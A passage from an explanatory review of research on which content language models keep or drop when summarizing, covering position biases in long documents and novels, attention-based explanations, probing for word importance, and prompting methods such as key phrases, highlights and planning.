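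Other remedies change the model itself. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) trained Mistral 7B on questions whose answers depended on passages of about 128 tokens within texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, to teach it that important information can appear anywhere. The new model, FILM-7B, lost much less information from the middle, but the tests involved finding information rather than summarizing. *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* (2026) describes a method from 2024 that moves a dummy passage through the input, measures how much attention the model gives each position regardless of content, and subtracts that amount. The method relies on one explanation of the U-shape and requires access to the model's internal calculations.

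### Newer models

Recent tests give mixed results. In the question-answering test by Li and colleagues, the answer's position affected GPT-5.2 about a tenth as much as it had affected GPT-3.5-Turbo in 2023. *MGAL* (2026), a set of tests on long documents in several languages, still found the lowest accuracy in the middle on tasks involving single words and whole paragraphs. But when models had to fill in a missing sentence, most did best in the middle. The paper attributes this to superficial clues, such as repeated words, rather than better understanding of that part.

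Long inputs remain harder to summarize. In *MMLDSum-LLM* (2026), which used long documents containing images, GPT-5's ROUGE-L score was 0.37 on documents of roughly 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and 0.29 on those approaching 64,000. Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from 0.35 to 0.27. Neglect of the middle could contribute to these drops, but a longer document also has more material to choose from, so two good summaries of it will probably share fewer words.

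The video study by Xu and colleagues comes closest to testing position in a current model's summaries. With sets of four leisure videos, GPT-5.4 covered the middle two 1.2% better than the first and last when the videos were short, and 2.0% worse when they were long. Both differences could be due to chance. A much more informative test would reorder the parts of long written documents and check which content units each summary keeps.

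Xu and colleagues also point out that a better model can have a larger position effect, because it keeps more detail from the parts of the document it covers best. Suppose one model keeps 60% of the important facts from the ends of a document and 50% from the middle, while another keeps 20% from everywhere. The first has the larger position effect but is still the better choice for someone who needs the middle.

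## Which parts of a novel do models and people write about?

People who summarize novels for Wikipedia spread their sentences fairly evenly over the book, while most language models write more about the ending. Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) found this difference in *Attention Flows* by comparing Wikipedia summaries of 150 novels with summaries by nine models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The difference is small on average, and it nearly disappears when the models write from memory instead of from the full text.

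### Matching sentences to chapters

The novels are all out of copyright in the United States and include *Middlemarch*, *Dracula* and *The Maltese Falcon*. They average 32 chapters and 147,173 tokens, or roughly 110,000 words. Each has a plot summary on Wikipedia that several people can edit.

Each model summarized every novel four times, with a different prompt each time. Two prompts included the full text, and two gave only the title and author, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in training. One prompt of each kind also included Wikipedia's guidelines for plot summaries. All four asked for "as many paragraphs as needed".

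Hicke and colleagues then used another model, GPT-OSS 120B, to identify which chapters each summary covered. They gave it the numbered sentences of a summary together with one chapter, and it marked whether each sentence described an event that happens in that chapter. A sentence could match several chapters or none. Chapters that only mentioned an earlier event did not count as matches.

Matching a summary to its novel is difficult because summaries of fiction seldom repeat the book's wording. *Exploring Content Selection in Summarization of Novel Chapters* (Ladhak, Li and colleagues, 2020) noted extreme paraphrasing and generalization in study guides. For *Attention Flows*, two annotators matched the Wikipedia summaries of four novels by hand, with a kappa of 0.74 for agreement. Against their agreed matches, a program that compared words had an F1 score of 22 out of 100, GPT-OSS 120B scored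 80, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest at 88. Hicke and colleagues used GPT-OSS because it was much cheaper.

### How much of the book a summary covers

| | Sentences per summary | Chapters matched per sentence | Chapters skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Wikipedia) | 38.5 | 2.0 | 22% |
| GPT 5.4 | 49.2 | 2.7 | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.0 | 2.0 | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 15.4 | 3.4 | 29% |
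| Llama 4 Scout | 54.7 | 2.2 | 35% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 20.4 | 2.1 | 36% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 18.5 | 2.0 | 38% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.0 | 4.5 | 43% |
| GLM 4 9B | 12.8 | 4.0 | 44% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 18.9 | 1.8 | 45% |

When summarizing a 32-chapter novel, people would leave out about seven chapters, GPT 5.4 five or six, and the smallest models about 14. Longer summaries didn't always cover more of the novel. Gemini 3.1 Pro covered nearly as many chapters as people did with a third fewer sentences, while Llama 4 Scout wrote the longest summaries of all and skipped 35% of chapters.

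The table understates how well the models summarize a book they can read, because half of each model's summaries were written from memory, with only the title in the prompt. Across all nine models, those summaries skipped an average of 42% of chapters. Summaries based on the full text skipped 27%, close to the 22% that human summaries skipped.

Summaries written from memory also had many more sentences that matched no chapter (23% to 24%, compared with 5% to 7% with the full text). Some of these sentences described events that never happen in the book, especially in the smaller models' summaries. In people's summaries, 9% of sentences matched no chapter, but these often gave background, such as the year the story is set.

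### The lean towards the ending

Hicke and colleagues matched a summary's sentences to chapters of the book and used two measures of where the matches fall. Mean position is the average place of the matched chapters, from 0 at the start of the book to 1 at the end. Skew measures the asymmetry of the distribution, and is negative when most matches come late with a thinner tail of earlier ones, positive in the reverse case, and 0 when the distribution is symmetric.

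Suppose three people each write 20 sentences about a novel with ten chapters, and every sentence matches one chapter. If we place each chapter at its midpoint, so that the first counts as 0.05 and the tenth as 0.95, the results are:

| | Sentences about chapters 1 to 10 | Mean position | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even summary | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Summary that favours the ending | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 5 | 0.66 | −0.78 |
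| Summary that favours both ends | 4, 3, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 4 | 0.50 | 0 |

The real differences are much smaller than in this example. People's summaries had a mean position of 0.54 and a skew of −0.06, so they leaned slightly towards the second half. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned the most, both with a mean position of 0.57 and a skew of −0.19. GLM 4 was almost balanced (0.51 and −0.01), and Llama 4 Scout leaned towards the first half (0.49 and 0.12).

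Hicke and colleagues say most models are much more biased toward the end of a novel than people are. The skew supports this, but the difference between average match positions of 0.54 and 0.57 is only about one chapter in a 32-chapter novel. The bias is easier to see in their plots of all 150 novels together, where the matches for GPT 5.4's sentences cluster in the last segment of the book.

With the full text, the models were closer to people on skipped chapters but further from them on position than with the title only. Without the Wikipedia guidelines, the average skew was −0.18 with the full text and −0.02 with the title only. Adding the guidelines changed these averages little (to −0.16 and −0.05).

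If the models simply considered endings the most important part of a novel, they should favour them when writing from memory too. They don't, so the lean seems to have something to do with processing the book itself. But there could be another explanation. For example, the models may remember famous openings better than famous endings, or may have learned these plots from summaries that people had written.

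Reordering a set of news articles could show whether their position affects what a model includes in its summary, but moving the last chapter of *Dracula* to the front would change the story. For novels, the next best test is to compare models with people who summarized the same books.

### Not the same as a U-shape

Most of the models in this study favoured only the end of the novel, whereas models that are "lost in the middle" favour both the beginning and the end. In the study's graphs, most models' summaries had a clear peak only at the end, while people's had slight peaks at the beginning, middle and end. Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also wrote disproportionately about the beginning.

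Mean position and skew can't detect a U-shape. In the ten-chapter example, the summary that focuses on both ends gets the same scores as the even one, so only the plots show the difference.

Models can still show a U-shape on novels when they are told what to write about. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (Deng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) divided 16 recent novels into pieces of about 4,000 tokens. GPT-4o listed the key facts in the pieces, from broad themes to small details, and wrote questions about them. Models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B then read each whole novel and answered each question about it with a short summary.

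The models included fewer key facts when the relevant passage came between 20% and 80% of the way through the book. The drop was largest for small details, with the share of key facts included up to ten percentage points lower than at the beginning or end. Larger models were affected about as much as smaller ones.

These results don't contradict those of Hicke and colleagues, because each question pointed to a particular passage. A model could both lose details from the middle of a novel and give the ending too much space. The two studies tested different models, though, and those that Deng and colleagues tested are older.

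### An attention test on one small model

When a language model writes a word, it gives each earlier piece of text a numerical weight, called attention, that controls how much that text influences the new word. Hicke and colleagues tested whether a model gives the most attention to the chapter it is summarizing. They recorded attention while Qwen 3.5 9B summarized the four novels that the annotators had matched by hand, then averaged the weights over each summary sentence.

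The chapter with the most attention was one that the sentence described in 63% of cases. The results varied greatly between books:

| | Chapters | Full text | Full text and guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Carmilla* | 17 | 86% | 95% |
| *Kazan* | 27 | 75% | 79% |
| *Kim* | 15 | 41% | 70% |
| *Rookwood* | 51 | 25% | 33% |

Accuracy was lower for longer books. *Kim* has the fewest chapters here, but it is far longer than *Carmilla*. Some of this decline is expected, because *Rookwood* has three times as many chapters as *Carmilla* and so offers many more wrong choices. The model still did better than chance on *Rookwood*.

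Hicke and colleagues suggest that misdirected attention may contribute to failures in summaries of long novels. That is plausible, but the test covers only one small model and four books. It also doesn't explain the emphasis on endings, because it measures whether attention goes to the right chapter, not whether the wrong guesses tend to come late in the book.

### How much the comparison can support

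Matching errors matter most for the smaller differences. The score of 80 comes from human summaries of only four novels, and vague sentences are probably harder to match than specific ones. For example, matching a statement that a couple "face many hardships" to particular chapters takes judgment. GPT 5.4 and people differ by five percentage points on skipped chapters, and matching errors could account for much of that. They are less likely to explain the lean toward late chapters, because the matching program would have to mistakenly favour late chapters more often for models than for people.

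Each novel also has only one human summary, so the study has no measure of how much two people would differ in the chapters they skip. Wikipedia's editors can fill gaps that earlier editors left, so their joint summary may cover the novel more evenly than one reader's would.

The summaries also differed in length. Two sentences about the ending make up 22% of a nine-sentence summary but only 4% of a 49-sentence one. This could explain some of the emphasis on the ending in the shortest summaries, but not in GPT 5.4's, which were longer than people's. Summaries based on the full text were also longer than those from memory, yet they emphasized the ending more.

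The models had probably seen most of these books in training, along with other people's summaries of them, and this is the hardest problem to correct. In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarize 25 classics from memory and from the full text. The same two models then judged which summaries were more complete. They usually chose those based on the full text, but for *Ulysses*, *Hamlet*, *The Divine Comedy* and *The Count of Monte Cristo*, they chose the ones from memory in many comparisons.

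*Evaluating book summaries from internal knowledge in Large Language Models* (2025) reports omitted details and factual errors in summaries that models wrote from memory, without the text. But if a model's summary of *Ulysses* from memory can rival the one it writes from the full text, the full-text summary may also draw partly on memory. The summaries from memory were closer to people's in their balance between early and late chapters. For a novel the models had never seen, the imbalance between early and late chapters could therefore be greater than Hicke and colleagues measured.

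### What readers of recent books noticed

An earlier study avoided most of this problem by using new books. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *FABLES*, hired 14 people who had already read one or more of 26 recent books, nearly all of them novels from 2023 or 2024. The readers checked the claims in five models' summaries, which averaged about 600 tokens, and commented on each summary as a whole. These are the percentages of summaries that drew each complaint:

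| | Any omission | Missing key events | Too much emphasis on something minor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 52% | 33% | 21% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 38% | 19% |
| Mixtral | 65% | 38% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 81% | 58% | 35% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 85% | 65% | 31% |

Some of the omissions were serious. One reader complained that GPT-4 Turbo had left out a character drinking a tea that causes an abortion. Another said that a summary by Claude never mentioned that everyone believes the heroine is human, which sets up the whole story. Readers also complained that the theme of water was left out of a summary of a novel full of pools and beaches.

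These percentages probably overstate how badly the models chose what to include. Readers were asked to comment on major omissions, and anyone who has enjoyed a long novel can name something a one-page summary leaves out. As with the short stories Subbiah and colleagues tested, there were no human summaries for comparison.

Kim and colleagues reported that Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo overemphasized endings. They called this systematic, but their percentages work out to only about five of Claude's 24 summaries and two of GPT-4 Turbo's 26. Still, nearly all the complaints about Claude's emphasis concerned the ending, which fits later results for newer models.

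The models may have overemphasized endings partly because they summarized each book in pieces and then merged the summaries. The pieces were up to 180,000 tokens long for Claude, up to 100,000 for GPT-4 Turbo and about 2,000 for the others. GPT-4 Turbo would summarize a 120,000-token book in two pieces, one covering the first five-sixths of the story and the other the last sixth. If the merged summary drew equally on both, half of it would cover the last sixth of the story.

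The last piece could also contain material that wasn't part of the story, such as acknowledgments or an author interview. This affected between 19% and 35% of summaries for every model except Claude. GPT-4 Turbo apparently took a mention of the author's social media accounts as part of a fantasy novel and invented two characters, an Instagram influencer and a TikTok creator. For two books, Claude refused to merge the summaries because one of them didn't seem to belong to the story.

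A focus on the ending could be a merit as well as a fault. The reader of the fantasy novel *Divine Rivals* thought Claude's summary concentrated too much on the last few chapters, but added that it was the only one so far to mention the final chapter.

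## Why do models make these choices?

Researchers can't yet explain why a language model keeps one fact and drops another. They understand the effects of position best. Both the training data and the design of a model can lead it to favour the start or end of a text. Researchers have much less evidence about why models prefer some kinds of content over others, such as the implications of a clinical trial over its comparison between groups.

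### Learning from existing summaries

Language models learn from text that includes many human summaries, such as paper abstracts, bullet points on news articles and Wikipedia plot summaries. By learning to predict these summaries, a model also learns what people usually include in them.

The clearest evidence that training data affects what models select comes from older, specialized models. The shuffling experiment by Kedzie and colleagues suggests that models trained on news learned to select content based largely on sentence order.

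Repeating this experiment with a large language model would be very expensive. Similar training data would explain why models from different developers select similar content, but so would similar architectures or tuning.

### Tuning on human preferences

After initial training, developers usually tune a language model on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which one they will prefer. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model.

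The raters' habits could therefore affect what the model keeps. In the RoSE study, crowdworkers gave longer summaries higher ratings, and their ratings hardly changed when they couldn't see the article. Raters like these would reward a summary for seeming complete, whether or not it contained the right facts.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) found that strong reward models also have position biases, favouring some answers because of their place in a list of options. It warned that tuning could pass these biases on to the models being tuned. But favouring the first option in a list differs from favouring the first part of a document. A direct test would compare a model's summaries of the same documents before and after preference tuning.

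### How attention favours some positions

Large language models are nearly all transformers, a design that processes text roughly like this:

1. The model splits the text into tokens and represents each one as a list of numbers.
2. In each layer, every token takes in information from other tokens. Attention weights determine how much each of them contributes.
3. A causal mask stops tokens from taking in information from later ones. As *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains, without the mask a model could look ahead during training at the words it is supposed to predict.
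4. A residual connection adds the new information to what the token already had, so the token keeps some of its own content.
5. The next layer repeats the process with the updated tokens. The model uses the last token to predict the next word.

Take the headline "Council closes pool" and treat each word as one token. Suppose every token gives equal weight to itself and all earlier tokens. This is how much each word contributes to the last token:

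| | Council | closes | pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, no residual connection | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Two layers, no residual connection | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Two layers, half of each token kept unchanged | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

After one layer, the three words contribute equally to "pool". In the second layer, "pool" takes in information from "closes" again, but "closes" now also contains information from "council". The first word, "council", therefore reaches "pool" by more routes than any other word, and its share rises to 0.61. The residual connection adds back much of the original content of "pool", which leaves the middle word, "closes", with the smallest share.

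*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that, without residual connections, the first token's share approaches 100% as the number of layers grows. Real models don't behave this way, and the paper leaves the difference as an open problem.

Two papers from 2026 explain it with residual connections. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, calculated the influence of each position in an untrained network. Let *x* be a token's position as a fraction of the text, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. With *H* layers and no residual connections, the token's influence on the last token is proportional to

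(ln(1/*x*))^(*H* − 1)

With one layer, every position has the same influence. With three layers, a token a tenth of the way through the text has 11 times the influence of one halfway through. Adding residual connections to the calculation produces a spike at the very end, so the graph of influence by position is U-shaped.

Chowdhury found this U-shape in a small version of Qwen2 before any training, when its parameters were still random. The most influential position had roughly 100 times the influence of the least influential one. After ordinary training, the ratio was about 1,000.

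Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, made similar predictions for ten trained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. They compared them with how strongly a small change to each token affected the model's next word. The average error was 0.09, where 0 is a perfect match, compared with 0.62 when the calculation left out residual connections. For five of the models, they made their predictions without using any information about what the text said.

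The base version of Qwen3 8B, which had not been tuned into an assistant, was one of the models with a U-shape. A model can therefore give the start and end more influence without preference tuning.

#### Position encoding

Attention weights depend on how well tokens match, so models also need a way to represent word order, called position encoding. One common method, ALiBi, lowers a token's attention score more the farther away the token is. Another, RoPE, rotates the numbers that represent each token by an angle that depends on its position, which can also reduce the weight of distant tokens.

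Both methods can favour recent tokens, while the causal mask favours early ones. In Wu and colleagues' calculations, a stronger distance penalty shifts the balance towards recent tokens, and more layers shift it towards early ones. But Chowdhury's untrained network had almost the same U-shaped curve with and without RoPE, so position encoding isn't necessary for that shape.

#### From influence to summaries

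These calculations describe how much a token can affect the next word, but a summary is a long series of words. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave connecting this influence to performance on actual tasks for future work. Chowdhury also says that influence doesn't directly measure how well a model finds information, but still calls the lost-in-the-middle problem a "structural inevitability", which is much too strong a claim to base on evidence about influence.

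Before training, the spike at the end covers only the last token. In Chowdhury's trained network, it had spread over the final 10% to 15% of the text. The architecture alone therefore can't explain why models write so much about the last chapters of a novel.

The tweet experiment by Olabisi and Agrawal also suggests that architecture alone doesn't cause the models' preference for early tweets. The preference disappeared when the tweets were shuffled, but if the architecture alone caused it, the models should still have favored whichever tweets came first.

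### How training changes the tendency

Wu and colleagues trained small networks to find the one item in a list of eight that matched a question. When the answer was equally likely to be anywhere in the training lists, the networks mostly favoured the start, and those with more layers favoured it more. When the answer was always first or last in training, networks with position encoding did worst on answers in the middle. This U-shaped pattern didn't appear with any of the other training sets, so the position of useful information in the training data matters too.

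Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a small Llama model from scratch on lists of 64 items. Some models had to repeat the whole list in any order, and usually started from the beginning. Others had to repeat only the last one to seven items, and did better with items nearer the end. When the GPT-2 models learned both tasks together, they recalled the middle of the list worst. The Llama model recalled nearly everything but tended to start from either end.

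Predicting ordinary text may require something similar. The next word often depends on the last sentence or two, but sometimes on a name from many pages earlier.

The architecture still mattered in this experiment. T5, which has a part that can look forwards and backwards through the list, showed no preference for the start, but an older kind of network that reads strictly from left to right did. Salvatore and colleagues also disrupted "attention sinks", early tokens that attract a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. This removed the preference for the start and made the models worse at repeating the whole list, but didn't affect their recall of the last few items. These results are good evidence that attention sinks help cause the preference, at least for lists of unrelated words.

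Large models can be much less sensitive to the answer's position. In the question-answering test by Li and colleagues, moving the answer changed accuracy in English by 6.8 percentage points for the smallest Qwen3 model they tested and 2.3 for the largest. In a separate multiple-choice test, they moved the correct answer between options A and D. Asking the same small model to think step by step reduced the gap between its best and worst positions from 15.3 points to 5.1. GPT-5.2's gap was 3.6 points with or without step-by-step thinking.

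### Which words models keep

Position can't explain why a model would drop a trial's dose and keep its conclusion when both are in the same sentence. Zhou and colleagues looked for a more general sense of importance, first in models' summaries and then inside the models.

Seven models summarized 3,000 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, 819 invented messenger chats and 100 French call-centre conversations. Each model summarized each text at ten lengths, which produced 274,330 summaries in total. A word's score is the share of a model's ten summaries that contain it.

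Names and central events usually scored highest, but some words that carry little meaning scored just as high. The word "in" scored at least 0.9 in news, as did "le" and "de" in French. A word can therefore score high just because it is hard to write a summary without it.

Zhou and colleagues compared every pair of models by the rank correlation between their word scores, then drew a map on which similar models are close together. They included three older methods: one favoured the first words of the text, one its most frequent words, and one (TextRank) words with many links to others. The language models formed one group, separate from the older methods.

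A stand-in for human importance was between the two groups on the map, though not necessarily close to either. It counted a word as important if the word appeared in the dataset's reference summary, so for news it mostly reflects the websites' own bullet points.

#### Do models from the same family agree more?

On this map, models were closer to others from their own family than to models of similar size. Trienes and colleagues found no consistent family effect when they compared claims instead of words. There are several possible reasons for the difference:

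- **Units.** Shared wording within a family would raise agreement on words but not on claims. However, the family groups became clearer when Zhou and colleagues concentrated on the ten most important words, which are often names that a model can't easily rephrase.
- **Data.** The family effect was stronger for news than for chats, although the models and the method were the same. Trienes and colleagues used neither kind of text.
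- **Measures.** Zhou and colleagues judged the groups from a two-dimensional map of average distances, which can distort small differences. Trienes and colleagues measured agreement on whether each claim was in or out.
- **Models.** Only two families in the word study, Llama and Qwen, had more than one member.

The share of the source's words that a model reuses could also matter. Across their ten summaries of a chat, the two Llama models used 63% and 78% of its words, while the four Qwen models used 48% to 56%. This difference would separate the families even if they chose the same facts. But the families' ranges overlapped for news, where the family effect was stronger.

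The choice of units still seems the most likely explanation, though the result for the top ten words counts against it. Scoring one set of summaries by both words and claims would settle the question.

### Looking for importance inside the model

Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which calculate separate attention weights. Zhou and colleagues added up the attention that each word received from the rest of the text before the model began its summary. They then checked whether the words with the most attention were the ones the model later kept.

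The main measure, nDCG@10, is 1 if a method ranks the ten most important words correctly, and lower if it puts less important words in their place. The best of the 512 attention heads in Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.77 on the chats. Its rank correlation over all words was only 0.35, so it was much better at finding a few important words than at ranking the rest.

The paper also reports that 505 of the 512 heads scored at least 0.5, which is less impressive given that TextRank scored 0.54 on the same chats without using the model. Adding up attention may also favour early words, because the causal mask allows more of the text to attend to them. On news, attention matched importance only weakly.

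#### Predicting importance from a layer

The researchers also used probes, small networks that they trained to predict each word's importance from the numbers inside the model. These are the nDCG@10 scores for probes that used all the layers together:

| | News: TextRank | News: probe | Chats: TextRank | Chats: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
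| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.82 |

The rank correlations over all words ranged from 0.64 to 0.67 for news and from 0.58 to 0.74 for chats. Larger models did not consistently score higher. Zhou and colleagues conclude that importance is far more predictable in chats than in news, but in this table the two are about equally predictable. Only the rank correlations support their conclusion, and only for five of the six models.

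When the researchers trained a separate probe on each layer, the probes on middle-to-late layers usually predicted best. For news, the rank correlation was highest at layer 9 of 16 in Llama 3.2 1B and at around layer 32 of 48 in Qwen2.5 14B.

A probe can learn a lot by itself, so Zhou and colleagues also trained probes on copies of the models with random parameters. These scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower on nDCG@10 than probes on the real models in English, and the gap was smaller for the French conversations. Training had therefore given the real models useful information about importance. But if probes on the real models score about 0.8 in English, probes on the random copies still reach roughly 0.6 to 0.7. Even a random model represents each word with its own pattern of numbers, so a probe can probably learn that "whether" is seldom important.

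#### Why prediction doesn't show cause

If a layer records which words are names, a probe could predict importance from that layer, because names are usually important. This could happen even if the model never used the record to choose what to include. The probe might also combine several clues that the model keeps separate. The control with random parameters can't rule out either possibility, because a random model hasn't learned to recognize names.

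To find out whether a layer affects which facts the model selects, researchers would have to change the layer. They could keep the text the same but alter how the layer represents "protested" in the Harwick item, so that the probe rates the word as more important. If the protest then appeared in more summaries, and an equally large random change had no such effect, the layer would be part of the cause. They could also switch off the attention heads that best match importance and see whether the model selects different facts. Zhou and colleagues leave such experiments to future work.

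## Does telling the model what the reader needs close the gap?

When a request for a summary leaves out who will read it and why, that omission may explain some of the differences between what models and people treat as important. Researchers have tried adding key phrases, highlights, plans and writing instructions, and most of these change the summary. But few experiments have included a description of what the reader needs, so there is little evidence on whether this would bring a model's choices closer to people's.

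### Three kinds of improvement

Suppose a model's summary of the Harwick item reports the closure, the loss and the cracks. A swimmer tries again and adds "Mention other places to swim" to the prompt. The new summary could be better in three ways:

- It includes the content named in the prompt, in this case the 14 miles to the nearest pool.
- Its whole selection is closer to what a person would choose.
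- It helps the swimmer do something, such as plan next week's swim.

A summary can improve in one way but not in others. For example, a summary that added the distance but dropped the closure would include the named content but be a worse match for what almost anyone would select.

### Key phrases in the prompt

In *Salient Information Prompting to Steer Content in Prompt-based Abstractive Summarization*, Xu, Karim and colleagues (2024) gave models a list of phrases to consider including in their summaries. A small model called SigExt chose the phrases. The researchers trained it on 1,000 documents from each dataset to find phrases that also appear in a document's human reference summary. For each new document, it picked 10 to 20 phrases, or 30 to 40 for scientific papers.

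They also trained a general version on seven other datasets, including news, patents and how-to guides. These are the ROUGE-1 scores (F1) for Claude Instant:

| | Plain prompt | Phrases from the general version | Phrases from the version trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 40.0 | 40.0 | 41.6 |
| News | 38.1 | 40.2 | 42.0 |
| Scientific papers | 44.4 | 44.7 | 45.2 |
| Meetings | 32.2 | 36.3 | 42.3 |

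The average gain was 4.1 points with the dataset-specific version of SigExt and 1.6 with the general version. For Mistral 7B, the gains were 2.2 and 0.4. Much of what SigExt adds therefore seems to be knowledge of what a particular dataset's reference writers tend to include. The gain was smallest for scientific papers. Xu, Karim and colleagues suggest that abstracts have a standard format, so the model could already predict what belongs in them. This fits the idea that a plain request leaves out something the model needs to know.

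People also checked what share of the atomic content units (single facts) in the reference summaries appeared in Claude Instant's summaries of 50 news articles and 50 chats. The share rose from 44% to 52% for news and from 54% to 63% for chats. After a correction for length, the gain was almost seven percentage points for news but only about two for chats.

Listing a phrase doesn't tell the model what the source says about it. In one chat, a friend asks Kim to bring back kimchi from Seoul, and she jokes that the other passengers would kill her. When "kimchi" was on the list, Mistral's summary included it but wrongly said the travellers would bring some back.

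### When the prompt gives away the answer

A summary can also move closer to a reference because the prompt reveals what the reference contains. Xu, Karim and colleagues gave Claude Instant phrases that appeared in each document's reference summary but not in the document itself. Its ROUGE-1 score for meetings was 48.2, up from 42.3 with SigExt's phrases. But its score on an automatic measure of faithfulness fell from 74.7 to 56.7, because the model was including content that wasn't in the document.

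The same problem can arise when the source supports every phrase. In the earlier example with four human summaries of the Harwick item, D included the closure, the housing sale and the protest. Suppose D's summary is the only reference, and a researcher adds the sale and the protest to the prompt:

| | Plain prompt | D's facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Facts in the model's summary | closure, loss, cracks | closure, sale, protest |
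| Share of D's facts included | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Pyramid score from all four people | 1.00 | 0.70 |

The model's selection now matches D perfectly but is further from what the four people had in common. Lin and Zeldes gave GPT-4 a similar hint by naming three of the salient entities, so its higher score afterwards is not evidence of better judgment.

This problem is less severe in SigExt's main results because SigExt had no access to the references for the test documents. *Domain Adapted Text Summarization with Self-Generated Guidelines* (Michail, Rudnikowicz and colleagues, 2025) uses references in a similar way. A model compares its own summaries with two human ones from the same field and writes general guidelines for later prompts. These guidelines can teach a model the field's conventions, which may not be what a particular reader needs.

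### Highlights in hospital notes

In *Improving Large Language Models' Summarization Accuracy by Adding Highlights to Discharge Notes* (2025), Koohi Habibi Dehkordi, Perl and colleagues marked the important content in the source itself. They used 15 discharge notes, which describe a patient's hospital stay, from two intensive care units for heart patients. A program highlighted every phrase that appeared in a list of medical terms the team had built earlier. GPT-4o then summarized each note twice, once without the highlights and once with them and an instruction to focus on the highlighted text.

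With highlights, the summaries included 96% of the important items on average, compared with 88% without highlights. The share rose for 13 notes and stayed the same for the other two. The summaries were about equally long in both conditions, so extra length doesn't explain the gain.

But these summaries were only 22% to 23% shorter than the notes. The researchers counted about 34 important items in an average 320-word note, or roughly one every nine words. Because the notes had so little to leave out, the study mostly tested whether GPT-4o could avoid losing details. The study's first author scored the summaries, and Koohi Habibi Dehkordi and colleagues acknowledge that manual scoring can be subjective.

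This is reasonable evidence for the first kind of improvement, in which the summary includes the content someone has marked. The researchers did not compare the results with human summaries, and no patients read them. The highlights were also not tailored to individual patients, although the researchers note that some may want only an overview.

### Asking the model to plan first

If a model can already identify what is important, it might only need to choose what to include before it starts writing. Du, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Long Document Long Form Summarisation with Self-Planning*, tested this with a method called HiGen. In its two-step version, the model first lists 30 key sentences. It then receives the document again with this list and writes a summary focused only on those sentences. For comparison, the researchers also used sentences chosen by LexRank, the older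 method based on links between similar sentences.

These are the ROUGE-L scores for 300 government reports, with the average summary length in tokens in brackets:

| | Plain prompt | LexRank's sentences | The model's own sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.5 (532) | 45.9 (520) | 47.2 (566) |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 (491) | 46.8 (650) | 47.2 (709) |
| Qwen3 32B | 43.2 (453) | 45.1 (533) | 46.4 (620) |

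All three models scored higher when given sentences they had chosen themselves than with a plain prompt. Qwen3 8B gained 4.1 points this way, but it gained 3.7 with sentences chosen by LexRank, so most of the benefit didn't depend on the model's own judgment. Qwen's summaries also became 44% longer, which could account for some of the gain. Llama's summaries grew by only 6%, so length is less likely to explain its smaller improvement.

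Xu, Karim and colleagues had tried a similar two-step method, in which the model extracted sentences and then turned them into a summary. On average, the method made no difference to Claude Instant's score and lowered Mistral's by 2.2 points. A separate planning step doesn't reliably help, and it gives the model no new information about the reader.

Du and colleagues also used a set of meeting transcripts in which each human reference answers a specific question. HiGen changed the scores on this set by less than one point. For one meeting about the design of a remote control, the reference explains only a disagreement about putting a small screen at the top. With or without a plan, Qwen3 8B's summary covered the screen's cost, the shape of the remote, the company's image and the placement of the buttons.

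The instructions printed in the paper were to cover key decisions, action items and important discussion points. They didn't include a question, although one may have come with the transcript. If the model wasn't told that the reader wanted to hear about the screen, better planning could hardly have helped.

### Describing how people write

In *Can Language Models Capture Human Writing Preferences for Domain-Specific Text Summarization?*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 200 students to summarize lecture notes on ten machine-learning topics. The students could choose any length and format. The resulting dataset, LecSumm, contains 2,000 summaries.

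The researchers looked for patterns in the summaries and turned them into four kinds of prompt. These asked for 300 to 500 words, a mix of long and short sentences, a detailed third-person summary with formulas and bullet points, or a general first-person summary in paragraphs. A fifth kind combined several of these requests. This is how often five models kept to the length limit:

| | Length limit alone | Combined with other requests |
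|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82% | 69% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 79% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 60% | 41% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 41% | 33% |

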